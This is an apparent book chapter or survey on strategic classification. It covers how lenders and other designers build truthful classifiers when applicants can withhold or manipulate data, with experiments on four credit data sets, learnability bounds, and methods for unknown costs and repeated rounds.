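The minimum cut finds the best truthful rule when the designer knows the population completely. A lender has only a sample, and its forms may have dozens of features. *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) develops three methods for this case, assuming that applicants can leave out any features but cannot change the ones they report. Withholding matters only because some honest applicants have gaps in their records; otherwise, the lender could refuse every incomplete form.

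Mincut, the first method, applies the network to the distinct records in the sample. It makes the fewest errors on that sample that any truthful rule can. A new applicant gets in if hiding some features would turn their form into a record that the rule accepts, and an applicant who cannot match any record is refused. With two scores that can take any value between 0 and 1, the chance of an exact match is zero, and Mincut refuses every new applicant. Sorting the values into a few bins helps, but only while the number of combinations stays small. (The network in the paper has source and sink the other way round, and a proof in its supplement prints the infinite links backwards. The definition in the published version is correct.)

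Hill-Climbing produces rules that also cover new cases, but it gives up Mincut's optimality on the sample. It uses the fact that, when people can withhold data, every truthful rule is a combination of smaller classifiers, with at most one for each possible set of available features. Each classifier uses a fixed set of features and rejects anyone who lacks one of them, and the combined rule accepts an applicant if at least one classifier does. Any such combination is truthful, because hiding a feature can only disqualify an applicant from some of the classifiers.

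The designer picks some sets of features and a standard method, such as logistic regression, for training a smaller classifier on each set. The algorithm then refits these classifiers in turn, training each only on the applicants whom all the others reject, since the rest will be accepted anyway. If each refit is optimal, the number of errors on the sample never rises and the process must stop. In the experiments, it usually stopped within five passes.

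The process can stop at a rule that isn't the best. Suppose it is run on the college's records with four classifiers, one for each set of scores. If all four start by refusing everyone, none of them changes, and the result is the best rule, with 52 errors. If all four start by accepting everyone, the classifiers for "no scores needed" and "A" switch to refusal. The classifier for B keeps accepting, because it is trained only on the B-only group, since the classifier for both scores already accepts the people who hold both. The classifier for both scores then has no one left to train on, and if it stays as it is, the process stops at 65 errors.

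The third method, incentive-compatible logistic regression, is the one that scales to many features. Ordinary logistic regression accepts an applicant when a weighted sum is at least zero:

β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β_k x_k ≥ 0.

The truthful version encodes every feature as a number that is never negative, records a blank as 0, and allows no feature a negative weight. Leaving something out can then only lower the sum. Training proceeds in small steps, as usual, and after each step the algorithm resets any negative weight to 0. (The published pseudocode also resets a negative β₀, which taken literally would make the rule accept everybody. The text restricts only the weights on features.)

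This method produces only weighted sums, and it ignores any feature whose high values are a bad sign. Suppose the form asks for the number of late payments, up to ten. The best non-negative weight for that number is probably zero. The lender can instead use ten minus the number of late payments, so that a clean record scores 10 and a blank scores 0, the same as ten late payments. The lender can also create a yes-or-no feature for each range, such as "none" or "one or two", and give each its own weight.

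### Results on four credit data sets

Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested the methods on credit-approval records from Australia (690 records, 15 features), Germany (1,000 records, 20 features), Poland (5,910 records, 64 features) and Taiwan (30,000 records, 23 features). They discarded records until both labels were equally common, which left 614, 600, 820 and 13,272 records respectively. A rule that refuses everyone would therefore be right about 50 per cent of the time. They also deleted a share of the feature values at random to imitate gaps that applicants had not created deliberately.

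They compared their methods with two common ways of handling missing values in ordinary logistic regression. One replaces each missing value with the feature's average or most common value, and the other fits a separate model for each combination of available features. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions, averaged over 100 runs, when a fifth of the values were missing and applicants also hid values whenever doing so helped them.

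| Features | Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | Hill-Climbing | 79.2 | 63.9 | 65.9 | 64.8 |
| Four | Mincut | 77.0 | 58.0 | 50.1 | 65.2 |
| Four | Truthful logistic regression | 78.8 | 65.4 | 63.9 | 49.9 |
| Four | Filled blanks | 79.1 | 58.0 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Four | Separate models | 54.5 | 50.8 | 51.1 | 59.0 |
| All, in bins | Hill-Climbing on four selected features | 79.4 | 63.2 | 69.4 | 64.9 |
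| All, in bins | Mincut | 53.4 | 50.3 | 49.9 | 55.0 |
| All, in bins | Truthful logistic regression | 80.5 | 65.3 | 77.3 | 66.7 |
| All, in bins | Filled blanks | 72.3 | 55.4 | 50.3 | 50.1 |

With four features, Hill-Climbing is the most dependable method, though not always the best. Mincut fails on the Polish data, where all four features are numerical and exact matches are rare. Binning the features raises Mincut's score to 69.2 per cent. With all the features, truthful logistic regression performs best in every country, and Mincut is not much better than refusing everyone.

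Filling in blanks did as well as Hill-Climbing in Australia and Poland when the lender used only four features. By chance, the filled-in values counted against applicants there, so hiding information rarely helped them. This was no longer true when the lender used more features.

If nobody hides anything, filling in missing values with all the features binned is correct 80.9, 65.9, 78.3 and 69.7 per cent of the time in the four countries, and truthful logistic regression is 0.4 to 3 percentage points less accurate. If people do hide things, truthful logistic regression is 8 to 27 points more accurate. A lender would therefore need to be very sure that its applicants hide nothing before choosing to fill in missing values instead.

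With the separate models, a small share of missing values in the training data can be enough for applicants to gain by hiding features. According to the supplement from Krishnaswamy and colleagues, the models were right 86.1 per cent of the time on complete four-feature records from Australia, even though applicants could hide features, because they rejected any combination of features that did not appear in the training data. With a tenth of the values missing, accuracy fell to 54.3 per cent, because each new combination in the training data gave applicants another model to try.

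The main text favours bins over inverted features such as "ten minus late payments", but the supplementary results for four features are mixed. Bins did better on the Australian and Polish data, while inversion did better on the German (66.1 against 65.1 per cent) and Taiwanese data (67.1 against 64.6). Truthful logistic regression scored 49.9 per cent on the Taiwanese data without either method, which suggests that high values of those four features were unfavourable signs.

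As in the spam experiments, a computer worked out the applicants' best responses. The random gaps are a further simplification, since real gaps are seldom random. For example, people with no credit history differ from people who have one, and the experiments do not show how well the methods would work with such gaps.

### Too many types, and bad news that goes to waste

A form with four questions, each with three possible answers and the option of a blank, allows 4⁴ = 256 types. With twenty such questions, the number is 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. The German data have twenty features, and balancing left 300 records for training in each run. Even a fast minimum-cut algorithm cannot compensate for the lack of data on types the lender has never seen.

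Extending a rule to people outside the sample is harder than computing the best rule on the sample. *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations* (2025) treats a closely related problem, in which a point that is at least as high as another on every feature must get at least as good a label. Once the labels are known, the best such rule can be computed in time polynomial in the number of points and features. Hill-Climbing is also hard to extend beyond the sample because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, and Krishnaswamy and colleagues had to restrict it to four features or to sixty small sets. Truthful logistic regression needs only one weight per feature, or one per bin.

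Missing values are a harder problem because some people really have nothing to report. In an example from Krishnaswamy and colleagues, applicants have a high score, a low score or no score on each of two admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Of those with a high ACT score and no SAT score, 60 per cent are qualified, but the best truthful rule still rejects them. If it accepted them, applicants with a high ACT score and a low SAT score, of whom only 30 per cent are qualified, would hide their SAT score to be accepted too.

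*I Prefer not to Say* (2022) starts from the opposite concern, that a model should infer nothing from a person's decision not to share optional data. Many countries forbid insurers to raise the base premium for customers who withhold such data, but insurers may offer a discount for sharing it. Non-negative weights work like discounts because sharing data can only raise a person's score. But when the decision is whether to grant a loan, a person who withholds data may be refused for lack of the extra points.

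The same logic makes some unfavourable information useless. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants with a clean record, 100 with late payments and 100 whose history is missing for innocent reasons, and that 90, 40 and 80 of them, respectively, would repay. If everyone reports honestly, the lender refuses only the late payers and makes 70 errors. If late payers can hide their history, the lender must either accept them along with the applicants whose history is missing, resulting in 90 errors, or refuse both groups, resulting in 130. However the missing histories are encoded, the best rule accepts everyone and ignores the late payments, even though they predict default well.

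Non-negative weights can also reduce accuracy when a feature drops out only because nobody inverted or binned it. There is some evidence that fixing the direction in which features count reduces accuracy only slightly. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025) compared loan-default models with and without such constraints on five public credit data sets, using three software libraries. It measured AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The constraints lowered AUC by an average of 0.6 to 0.9 per cent, depending on the library, and typically by less than 0.2 per cent on the two largest data sets. But these constraints can let late payments count against an applicant, whereas a truthful classifier must also count a blank at least as heavily as the worst record anyone could disclose.

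## How much data truthful learning needs as features multiply

When the credit forms had many features, truthful logistic regression did much better than the minimum cut. Both methods produce truthful rules, but they differ in how many rules they can produce. Zhang and Conitzer worked out how this affects the number of records a designer needs.

A class of rules is learnable if some finite number of records is enough, whatever the population, to find a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best in the class with probability at least 1 − δ. When nobody alters their data, the number needed grows in proportion to

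(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

so a class with an infinite VC dimension is not learnable.

### Counting errors after agents respond

Zhang and Conitzer's first method, incentive-aware ERM, picks the rule in a class H with the lowest strategic loss on the sample. For each honest record x_i, the designer checks whether f accepts any report that person could send, and compares the answer with the correct label:

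(1/m) × Σ | max f(x′) − label_i |, where the maximum is over all x′ with x_i → x′.

Since the effective classifier f̂ already accounts for gaming, the standard theory applies once we replace H with Ĥ, the class of effective classifiers. The number of records needed is proportional to (VC dimension of Ĥ + log(1/δ))/ε² and does not depend on the VC dimension of H itself. No method can reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

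Gaming can make Ĥ much simpler than H. Suppose the bank customers can understate their savings but not overstate them, and H contains every possible rule, including odd ones such as accepting only balances that end in a 7. H can label any set of balances in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite. But a customer with 5,000 can show any smaller balance, and so is accepted if the rule accepts at least one balance no higher than 5,000. Whatever rule the bank publishes, the effective classifier is a cut-off at the lowest accepted balance, so Ĥ has VC dimension 1.

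Gaming can also raise the VC dimension of a simple class. The following example is adapted from Zhang and Conitzer, who use binary numbers instead of certificates. Suppose there are three applicants and eight certificates, one for each group that could be formed from the three, including the empty group. Each applicant can obtain exactly the certificates for the groups they belong to. Every rule in the class accepts a single report and refuses all others, so the class has VC dimension 1 when applicants report honestly. When applicants instead report whichever certificate gets them accepted, the rule that accepts only the certificate for {1, 3} admits applicants 1 and 3 and refuses applicant 2. The eight such rules, one for each certificate, produce all eight labellings of the three applicants. With n applicants and 2^n certificates, gaming raises the VC dimension from 1 to n.

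The example needs many possible misreports, and it has them because each applicant can obtain half of all the certificates. Cohen, Mansour and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* that any such example needs many misreports. If nobody can pass for more than k other types and H has VC dimension v, then the VC dimension of Ĥ is at most on the order of v·log(kv).

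The proof is a counting argument. The outcomes for n agents under a rule depend only on how the rule labels their true features and the reports they could make, which is at most n(k + 1) points. A class with VC dimension v can label that many points in at most about (nk)^v ways. Labelling n agents in every possible way takes 2^n labellings, which grows faster than (nk)^v as n increases.

Because of the logarithm, the amount of data needed grows slowly as people gain more ways to cheat. Going from 10 possible misreports per person to 1,000 only triples log k. Cohen and colleagues constructed classes for which the VC dimension reaches v·log k, so the logarithm cannot be removed. Incentive-aware ERM requires only the reports open to the people in the sample, not the whole reporting structure.

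### Searching only truthful rules

Zhang and Conitzer's second method, incentive-compatible ERM, discards every rule in H that is not truthful and runs ordinary ERM on the rest. It can count errors directly on the honest records. The number of records it needs depends on the VC dimension of the truthful rules in H. A truthful rule is its own effective classifier, so these rules belong to both H and Ĥ, and the method never needs more data than ordinary ERM or incentive-aware ERM on the same class.

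However, the best remaining rule may be worse. In the certificate example, a rule that accepts only the certificate for {1, 3} is not truthful, because it refuses applicant 1's honest report. Each truthful rule in the class accepts at most one applicant. If all three applicants are qualified, the best truthful rule therefore refuses two, while a rule that accepts the certificate for {1, 2, 3} would admit all three.

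This happens even though the reporting structure in the example is transitive and the revelation principle therefore holds. The truthful equivalent of "accept the certificate for {1, 3}" also accepts the honest reports of applicants 1 and 3. It accepts three reports in total, so it is not in a class whose rules accept only one. With transitivity, incentive-aware ERM on H matches incentive-compatible ERM on Ĥ, but it may not match incentive-compatible ERM on H. A designer who chooses a simple class of rules and then keeps only the truthful ones can therefore lose accuracy.

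### When truthfulness is the only restriction

Suppose now that H contains every possible rule. Ordinary ERM then fails to generalise unless there are few types, because it can memorise the sample and label everyone else arbitrarily. Zhang and Conitzer found that requiring truthfulness can be enough to make learning possible.

A type x can reach a type y if a chain of possible misreports leads from x to y, such as x → a → b → y. A set of types is independent if no member can reach another. The intrinsic VC dimension of a reporting structure is the size of its largest independent set, and it equals the VC dimension of the class of all truthful rules.

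To see why, suppose x can reach y. A truthful rule that accepts y must accept the type just before y in the chain, then the one before that, and so on back to x. No truthful rule can therefore accept y and reject x, so any set that truthful rules can label in every way must be independent. Conversely, take an independent set and choose any subset of its members to accept. The rule that accepts everyone who can reach a chosen member is truthful, and it rejects the other members of the set because none of them can reach a chosen one.

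The number of records needed for incentive-compatible ERM is therefore at most proportional to (intrinsic VC dimension + log(1/δ))/ε², whatever class the designer starts from. Zhang and Conitzer argue that truthfulness can by itself serve as regularisation, a restriction that keeps a method from fitting accidents of the sample. For the bank, the intrinsic VC dimension is 1, because the larger of any two balances can reach the smaller. Even if the bank has no idea which balances predict repayment, it can find the best truthful rule with about as much data as it needs to fit a cut-off. For the college with two test scores that applicants may hide, the largest independent set consists of "A only" and "B only", so the intrinsic VC dimension is 2, compared with 4 for unrestricted rules.

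If the reporting structure is transitive, the same bound covers incentive-aware ERM, since every effective classifier is then truthful.

### What truthfulness saves with twenty features

Zhang and Conitzer illustrate their theorem with a single feature, the savings balance. They do not calculate results for more features, but the figures below follow directly from the theorem.

Suppose a form has d items, such as references and certificates, each of which an applicant either has or lacks. Applicants can hide items but cannot invent them, so one type can reach another exactly when it has every item the other has. An independent set is therefore a family of sets of items, none of which contains another. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that the largest such family consists of all the sets with half of the items (rounded down if d is odd), so its size is the binomial coefficient C(d, ⌊d/2⌋).

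| Items on the form | Possible types | Intrinsic VC dimension | VC dimension of linear rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 252 | 11 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 184,756 | 21 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 155,117,520 | 31 |

The VC dimension of a class of unrestricted rules equals the number of types. Requiring truthfulness reduces the VC dimension by a factor of about four with ten items and less than six with twenty. Each additional item still almost doubles the data needed.

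The reason is clearest when every applicant has exactly ten of the twenty items. No applicant can then pass for one of a different type, so truthfulness does not restrict how a rule labels them, and the lender has 184,756 separate labels to learn, one for each type of applicant. If all types are equally common, 10,000 records cover at most 5.4 per cent of them. If there is also no pattern in which types repay, the lender must guess the rest and will be wrong about at least 47 per cent of applicants on average.

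The problem is worse when items carry values, because people cannot misreport one complete form as another. Twenty questions with three possible answers each give 3²⁰ complete forms, or about 3.5 billion, and together these are an independent set. Even one real-valued feature that people can hide but not change makes the intrinsic VC dimension infinite.

The guarantee holds for one real-valued feature that people can only lower, such as the savings balance, but fails with two. Suppose applicants can understate both their savings and their income, and consider everyone for whom the two add up to 100,000. Of any two such people, one has higher savings and the other has a higher income, so neither can imitate the other. The set is infinite, and truthful rules can label any number of its members in every possible way. Rounding each feature to ten levels reduces the intrinsic VC dimension to 10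 for two features, but with six features it is 55,252.

These are worst cases, and most of a real population may belong to a few common types. Still, the credit experiments by Krishnaswamy and colleagues showed a similar problem. When the minimum cut used all the features without binning, its accuracy was between 49.6 and 49.9 per cent in all four countries. Truthfulness has to be combined with a restricted class of rules if a form has more than a handful of features.

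Truthful logistic regression uses only weighted sums of the features, so with twenty features its VC dimension is at most 21. Ordinary linear classifiers have the same bound without being truthful. With many features, then, most of the reduction in training data comes from restricting the classifier to linear rules, and the main benefit of truthfulness is that nobody has a reason to alter their data.

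Krishnaswamy and colleagues' Hill-Climbing method instead limits n, the number of smaller classifiers it combines. They proved that if each classifier comes from a class with VC dimension v and there are m records, the combined rule's error rates on the sample and in the population differ by at most about √(vn/m), ignoring logarithmic factors. The version with sixty small feature sets used linear classifiers on one or two features each, so vn was at most 180.

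### Agents with different preferences and costs

So far everyone has wanted acceptance, and a misreport has been either possible or impossible. Sundaram and colleagues also let agents differ in r, the value they place on acceptance, which may be negative. Their strategic VC dimension is the largest number of such agents that a class of rules can label in every possible way after best responses. If this number is v, minimising the strategic loss requires at most the order of

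(v·log(v/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε²

records, each of which must include the person's r as well as their features.

If nobody is indifferent, separable costs limit the strategic VC dimension to 2. To get the label they want, an agent is willing to make any report y with c2(y) ≤ c1(x) + |r|, so of any two agents, one is willing to make every report that the other is. If both want acceptance, the more willing agent is accepted whenever the other is, so no rule can accept only the less willing one. The same argument applies to two agents who both want to be refused. Among any three agents, at least two want the same label, so no class of rules can label all three in every way.

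Sundaram and colleagues consider separable costs unrealistic. Under such costs, if one student averages 80 in mathematics and 95 in literature and another has the opposite grades, at least one of them could swap the two grades at no cost. The researchers therefore studied linear rules under costs that behave like a distance.

If the cost of a change depends only on the change itself, and not on who makes it, gaming adds nothing to the data that linear rules need. The strategic VC dimension with d features is d + 1, as it would be for honest agents, and it falls by one for each independent direction in which changes are free. To see why, scale the weights w so that w·x + b measures the cost of crossing the boundary. An agent then ends up accepted exactly when

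w·x + b ≥ −r.

Each agent's r shifts the test by a known amount, but the designer still chooses only d weights and one constant, so the shift adds no freedom to fit the data.

However, if the cost of the same change can differ from person to person, the strategic VC dimension of linear rules can be infinite, even with two features and everyone equally keen to be accepted. The proof resembles the certificate example. Place n agents at the centre of a circle and mark 2^n points on its edge, one for each possible group of agents. Suppose each agent can profitably move anywhere inside a polygon whose corners are the points for the groups that the agent belongs to, together with their mirror images on the opposite side. A straight line that separates one marked point from all the others crosses the polygons of exactly the agents in that point's group, so a rule that accepts everything on that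 point's side of the line accepts only those agents. Straight lines can therefore produce all 2^n labellings for every n.

Having enough data does not guarantee that a designer can compute the best rule. If everyone faces the same costs, Sundaram and colleagues' fast method for finding an error-free linear rule works whenever every unqualified agent wants acceptance at least as much as any qualified agent does, including when all agents value it equally. With arbitrary preferences, finding such a rule is NP-hard, though it requires no more data. Fees, by contrast, fail when unqualified borrowers value the loan more than qualified ones do.

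### A small step that makes a simple class unlearnable

The examples in which gaming made learning harder relied on reporting structures or costs that looked contrived. But Filmus, Moran and colleagues (2026) proved in *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* that an easily learned class can become unlearnable even when there is a single feature and everyone can simply move a short distance. They constructed a class of rules on the number line with a VC dimension of 1 whose effective classifiers have an infinite VC dimension, whatever fixed distance agents can move.

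They explain the idea with a simpler version. It has one rule for every group S of the numbers from 1 to n. Each rule has its own small offset, whose decimal digits record the group. For S = {1, 3}, the digits in the first and third decimal places are 1, so the offset is 0.101. The rule adds this offset to each number in the group and accepts only the results, 1.101 and 3.101.

Different groups have different offsets, so no two rules accept the same number. The class therefore cannot label two points in every possible way, because that would require one rule that accepts both points and another that accepts only the first, and both rules would then accept the first point. Its VC dimension is therefore 1. Learning from honest data is easy because one accepted number, such as 1.101, identifies the rule.

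Suppose agents at 1⅓, 2⅓ and 3⅓ can now move by up to 1/3. The rule for {1, 3} accepts the first agent, who can move down to 1.101, and the third, who can move down to 3.101. It refuses the second, who is more than 1/3 away from both points. In general, a rule accepts the agent at i + ⅓ exactly when i belongs to the group, so the rules can label all n agents in every possible way. Accepting the agent at 1⅓ now reveals only that the group contains 1, because the agent can reach the accepted point whatever its later decimal places are. Filmus and colleagues placed copies of the construction for every n, at many different scales, along the same line to obtain an infinite VC dimension for every distance.

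This result concerns errors after agents best respond, and a different loss can change the answer. *Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (2022) uses a loss that also penalises a rule for giving agents a reason to manipulate. Under that loss, every class with finite VC dimension has a learning method that works for any reporting structure, provided the method may output a rule from outside the class.

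### Rules and costs that a formula can describe

No lender would accept applicants according to a code hidden in the decimal places of their income. Filmus and colleagues turned this intuition into a theorem about rules and costs that can be written as formulas. Suppose one formula describes the whole class of rules, with k adjustable numbers that pick out a particular rule, and another describes which reports are feasible for each agent given the costs. If both formulas use only arithmetic, comparisons, exponentials, logarithms, and the logical terms "and", "or", "not", "for all" and "there exists", the effective classifiers are always learnable.

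The proof starts from the fact that gaming adds only one "there exists" to the formula. An agent with features x is accepted if there exists a y that the agent can report and the rule accepts. The effective classifiers are therefore defined by a formula of the same kind, with the same k adjustable numbers.

The rest of the proof uses a branch of logic that studies "tame" sets. Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that any set of real numbers described by such a formula consists of finitely many points and intervals. A later theorem by Johnson and Laskowski implies that a family of such sets with k adjustable numbers can label m points in at most C·m^k ways, for some constant C. There are 2^m possible labellings, which is more than C·m^k once m is large enough, so the VC dimension is finite. For a weighted score over three features, k is 4. If C were 1, the limit would be 16 points, since 2¹⁶ and 16⁴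 are both 65,536, while 2¹⁷ is larger than 17⁴.

The decimal code does not satisfy the theorem's conditions. It needs rules that accept more and more separate points, and a single formula of this kind cannot produce them.

Most of the rules designers use satisfy the conditions, including linear and polynomial scores, decision trees of limited depth, and neural networks of a fixed size with the usual activation functions. So do most common measures of distance. Costs may differ between agents, as long as the differences follow a formula. In one of Filmus and colleagues' examples, the second feature measures an agent's resources, and agents with more resources can move further. Linear rules remain learnable in that example. Sundaram and colleagues' polygons could make linear rules unlearnable because no single formula described the costs for every number of agents.

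The theorem is less helpful for deciding how many records to collect, because the constant C comes from a proof that gives no way to calculate it. When the formulas use only polynomials and no "there exists" or "for all", Filmus and colleagues obtain an explicit bound on the VC dimension of the order of k²·l·log D, where l is the number of features and D measures the complexity of the formulas. For linear rules with twenty features, k²·l is 8,820, whereas Sundaram and colleagues show that the VC dimension is exactly 21 if everyone faces the same straight-line distance cost.

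Learnability can fail again if formulas may use the fractional part of a number, which turns 3.7 into 0.7. Filmus and colleagues describe a class with a VC dimension of 1 in which each rule accepts one point between each pair of neighbouring whole numbers, apart from a gap near zero. A single adjustable whole number determines where all of these points lie. Once agents can move a fixed distance of less than ½, that one number can produce every labelling of arbitrarily many agents. Ordinary rounding is safe if the feature has a limited range, because the rule then amounts to a finite list of comparisons. An example is a rule that rounds incomes between 0 and 200,000 to the nearest thousand.

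## When the designer does not know the costs

The lender who wants to accept everyone with a true score above 5 publishes a cut of 7, because applicants will add up to 2 points to be accepted. The algorithms described so far assume that the designer knows this limit, or the reporting structure that follows from it. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) object that this assumption removes most of the difficulty. If the cost of a change depends only on its distance, a designer who knows the cost exactly can shift the boundary to match and lose no accuracy to gaming.

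### Small errors in the estimate

Suppose half of all applicants have a true score of 4.95 and default, and the other half have 5.05 and repay. If applicants can add 2 points, the cut of 7 approves only those who repay. If they can add 2.1, everyone is approved, and if they can add only 1.9, nobody is. In both cases, a 5 per cent error in estimating how much applicants can add makes the lender wrong about half of them. If true scores were spread evenly between 0 and 10, the same error would affect only 1 per cent of applicants, so the number of wrong decisions depends on how many people are close to the boundary.

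Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove a general version for linear classifiers. Their cost functions rise with the distance between true and reported features, and can give each direction of change a different weight. For any two such functions with different weights, however similar, there is a population that can be classified perfectly under either one, but a classifier that is perfect under one may do no better than chance under the other. So without assumptions about the data, a designer who guesses a single cost function has no useful guarantee.

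They construct that population to be as unfavourable as possible, but they also find large losses when the qualified and unqualified agents each follow a bell-shaped distribution. The losses come from features that cost little to change, because the distance people can move is inversely related to the cost. If a feature costs 0.01 per unit, an applicant willing to spend 2 can move it by 200 units. If the true cost is 0.011, the applicant can move it by only 182. For a feature that costs 1 per unit, the same error of 0.001 changes the distance by only 0.002. In one of Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's illustrations, where some directions cost very little, errors of one part in ten billion are enough to push the classifier's accuracy towards that of a coin toss as the number of features grows.

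Overestimating gaming to be safe does not solve this, because it keeps out qualified applicants who need to alter their data to be accepted, as well as unqualified ones. Suppose a lender assumes that applicants can add 2.1 points and publishes a cut of 7.1. If they can really add only 2, the applicants with 5.05 can reach only 7.05, and the lender refuses everybody.

### Preparing for the worst plausible cost

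Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld instead list the plausible costs and choose the classifier with the lowest worst-case error across them, which is a minimax rule. Suppose true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the lender knows only that applicants can add between 1 and 3 points.

| Published cut | Errors if they can add 1 | Errors if they can add 2 | Errors if they can add 3 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
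| 6 | 0% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | 10% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 8 | 20% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

The lender should publish 7. A cut of 8, which assumes the most gaming, has a worst case twice as bad.

For a linear classifier with weights w, the cost of altering data matters only through one number, G(w), the most that an agent can raise their score before the cost exceeds the benefit. This makes it feasible to search over all plausible costs even when there are many features and each cost covers changes in every direction. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld's algorithm calculates the range that G(w) could take, sorts the training records by the points at which their losses change, and checks those points in order. It finds the worst cost for a given classifier in little more time than it takes to sort the records.

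The designer then has to improve the classifier against that worst case. Training usually works by small downhill steps, which reliably find the lowest point only if the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld replace the error count with a "strategic hinge loss". For a label of +1 or −1, the loss on one record is

max(0, 1 − label × (w·x + b + G(w))).

G(w) is convex, but it enters the objective with a minus sign for qualified agents, which makes the objective non-convex. Adding a penalty of λ·G(w), with λ at least as large as the share of qualified agents in the population, offsets the negative terms and restores convexity. The penalty also discourages large weights on features that people can easily change. An ordinary penalty on the size of the weights would have to be extreme to have the same effect, because it ignores how easily each feature can be changed.

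After T steps, the classifier's worst-case loss exceeds the lowest possible one by at most a constant times 1/√T, so halving this bound takes four times as many steps. For the usual measures of distance, this rate does not depend on the number of features. A version that reads the data in small batches is almost as fast.

One weakness of this guarantee is that it compares the classifier's error rate with the best achievable hinge loss, which is never lower than the error rate and can be much higher. The guarantee also does not cover a true cost outside the designer's list, although Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld conjecture that performance would decline gradually. Making the list longer can worsen the worst case. If the lender in the table allowed for applicants adding anything from 0 to 4 points, the worst case at a cut of 7 would rise from 10 to 20 per cent.

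Levanon and Rosenfeld's method, which did well in the rerun of the spam experiment, addresses a different problem, that of training a classifier when applicants' responses change abruptly. An applicant with a true score of 5.01 jumps to 7, while one with 4.99 stays put, and training by small steps cannot handle this jump. Their method replaces the jump with a smooth approximation, so that training can take the applicants' responses into account at every step. Any mistake in the assumed cost function still carries over to the classifier. Podimata adds that in many of the settings that motivate this research, the designer's loss has no natural smooth version once agents respond.

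### Learning from published rules

A lender that makes decisions every week could publish a rule, see how people react and adjust it. Jinshuo Dong and colleagues analysed this approach for a designer who does not know the agents' costs in *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2018). The usual measure of success is Stackelberg regret, which is the designer's total loss over all rounds minus the total loss under the best single rule, had agents responded to that rule throughout. According to Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld, Dong and colleagues limit this regret even if an adversary picks the costs and features, as long as only unqualified agents alter their data.

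Learning from published rules is harder than ordinary learning because the designer sees only altered features. An applicant who shows a score of exactly 7 when the cutoff is 7 may have a true score anywhere between 5 and 7, so the lender cannot tell whether a cutoff of 7.5 would have kept that person out.

Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, avoid this problem by occasionally accepting everybody. Applicants who are certain to be accepted have no reason to alter their features, so the designer sees the true ones. Suppose there are n candidate rules, one of which never makes a mistake, and T applicants who arrive one at a time. For each applicant, the designer uses a rule that accepts everyone with probability p = √(ln n / T), and otherwise publishes a candidate rule drawn at random from those not yet eliminated. After each accept-everyone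 round, the designer eliminates every candidate rule that would have misclassified that applicant.

If many of the remaining rules would be wrong about an applicant, an accept-everyone round removes many of them. If few would be wrong, a randomly drawn rule is probably right. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 applicants, p is about 2.6 per cent, so the designer accepts about 263 applicants unconditionally. The randomly drawn rules make at most (ln n)/p mistakes on average, which is also about 263. The total is at most about 530 mistakes, whereas trying each rule until it fails could lead to 999.

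The advantage disappears in long runs. Hutton and colleagues prove that the number of mistakes must then grow with the number of other types each agent can pass for, whether or not the method is randomised. When every candidate rule makes some mistakes, their method's regret grows in proportion to √(T ln n), as it does when nobody alters their data, whereas the best earlier method had regret of order T^(3/4). To achieve this, the designer must be willing to publish rules outside the original list, such as "accept everyone", and must reveal each randomly drawn rule before the applicant responds.

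But Hutton and colleagues assume that the designer knows the reporting structure. Without that knowledge, the designer cannot tell what an applicant would have reported under each of the other rules, even after seeing the applicant's true features. Their method therefore deals with hidden features but does not solve the problem of unknown costs. For an unknown structure, they cite a 2023 result that the number of mistakes must grow in proportion to the number of candidate rules, so learning would be very slow for any realistic list.

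Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld raise the more practical objection that a designer can have low regret over many rounds and still get a disastrous result in one of them, and that some designers get only one attempt. They mention financial regulation, where repeated changes may be impossible, and education, where testing rules on students may be unethical.

### People who game better than others

In all these examples, everyone could add the same number of points. Suppose instead that half of applicants can add 1 point and half can add 3, and the lender cannot tell which are which. A published cut of 7 is an effective cut of 6 for the first half and 4 for the second. If true scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the lender misclassifies 10 per cent of applicants, and no other cut does better. The minimax lender also faced an error of up to 10 per cent, but could have removed it by finding out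 how much people can add. This lender's errors remain even though it knows what share of applicants can add each amount.

A high report may come from someone with a high true score or from someone who is good at gaming. Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik call this "muddled information". Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) explain in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that in classical signalling models an observer can infer people's types from their behaviour because better types find a high signal easier to send. When people also differ in gaming ability in ways the observer cannot see, the signal reveals less about their types.

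A linear rule makes the effect easy to calculate. Suppose the lender sets credit limits, and the ideal limit for each person equals their true score x, measured so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1. The lender publishes a weight β and grants β times the reported score, plus a constant. If the cost of exaggeration rises with its square, a person with gaming ability g adds g·β to their score, so doubling the reward per point doubles the exaggeration. Let g have a variance of 6.25 and no connection with x. The constant can correct for average exaggeration but not for individual differences, and the mean squared error is

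(1 − β)² + 6.25·β⁴.

The first term is the error from giving the true score too little weight, and the second is the noise from gaming. A weight of 1, which is perfect on honest data, gives an error of 6.25, while ignoring the score and giving everyone the same limit gives an error of 1. The best weight is about 0.37, with an error of 0.51.

### Stable rules and best rules

Many companies deal with gaming by retraining the model on recent data whenever its accuracy drops. In this example, if people have responded to a weight of β, the weight that best fits the resulting data is

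1 / (1 + 6.25·β²).

A lender who starts with a weight of 1 moves to 0.14, then 0.89, then 0.17, and ends up swinging between about 0.2 and 0.8. When the weight is low, few people exaggerate, so the data look trustworthy and the lender gives them more weight in the next model. People then exaggerate more, and the lender lowers the weight again.

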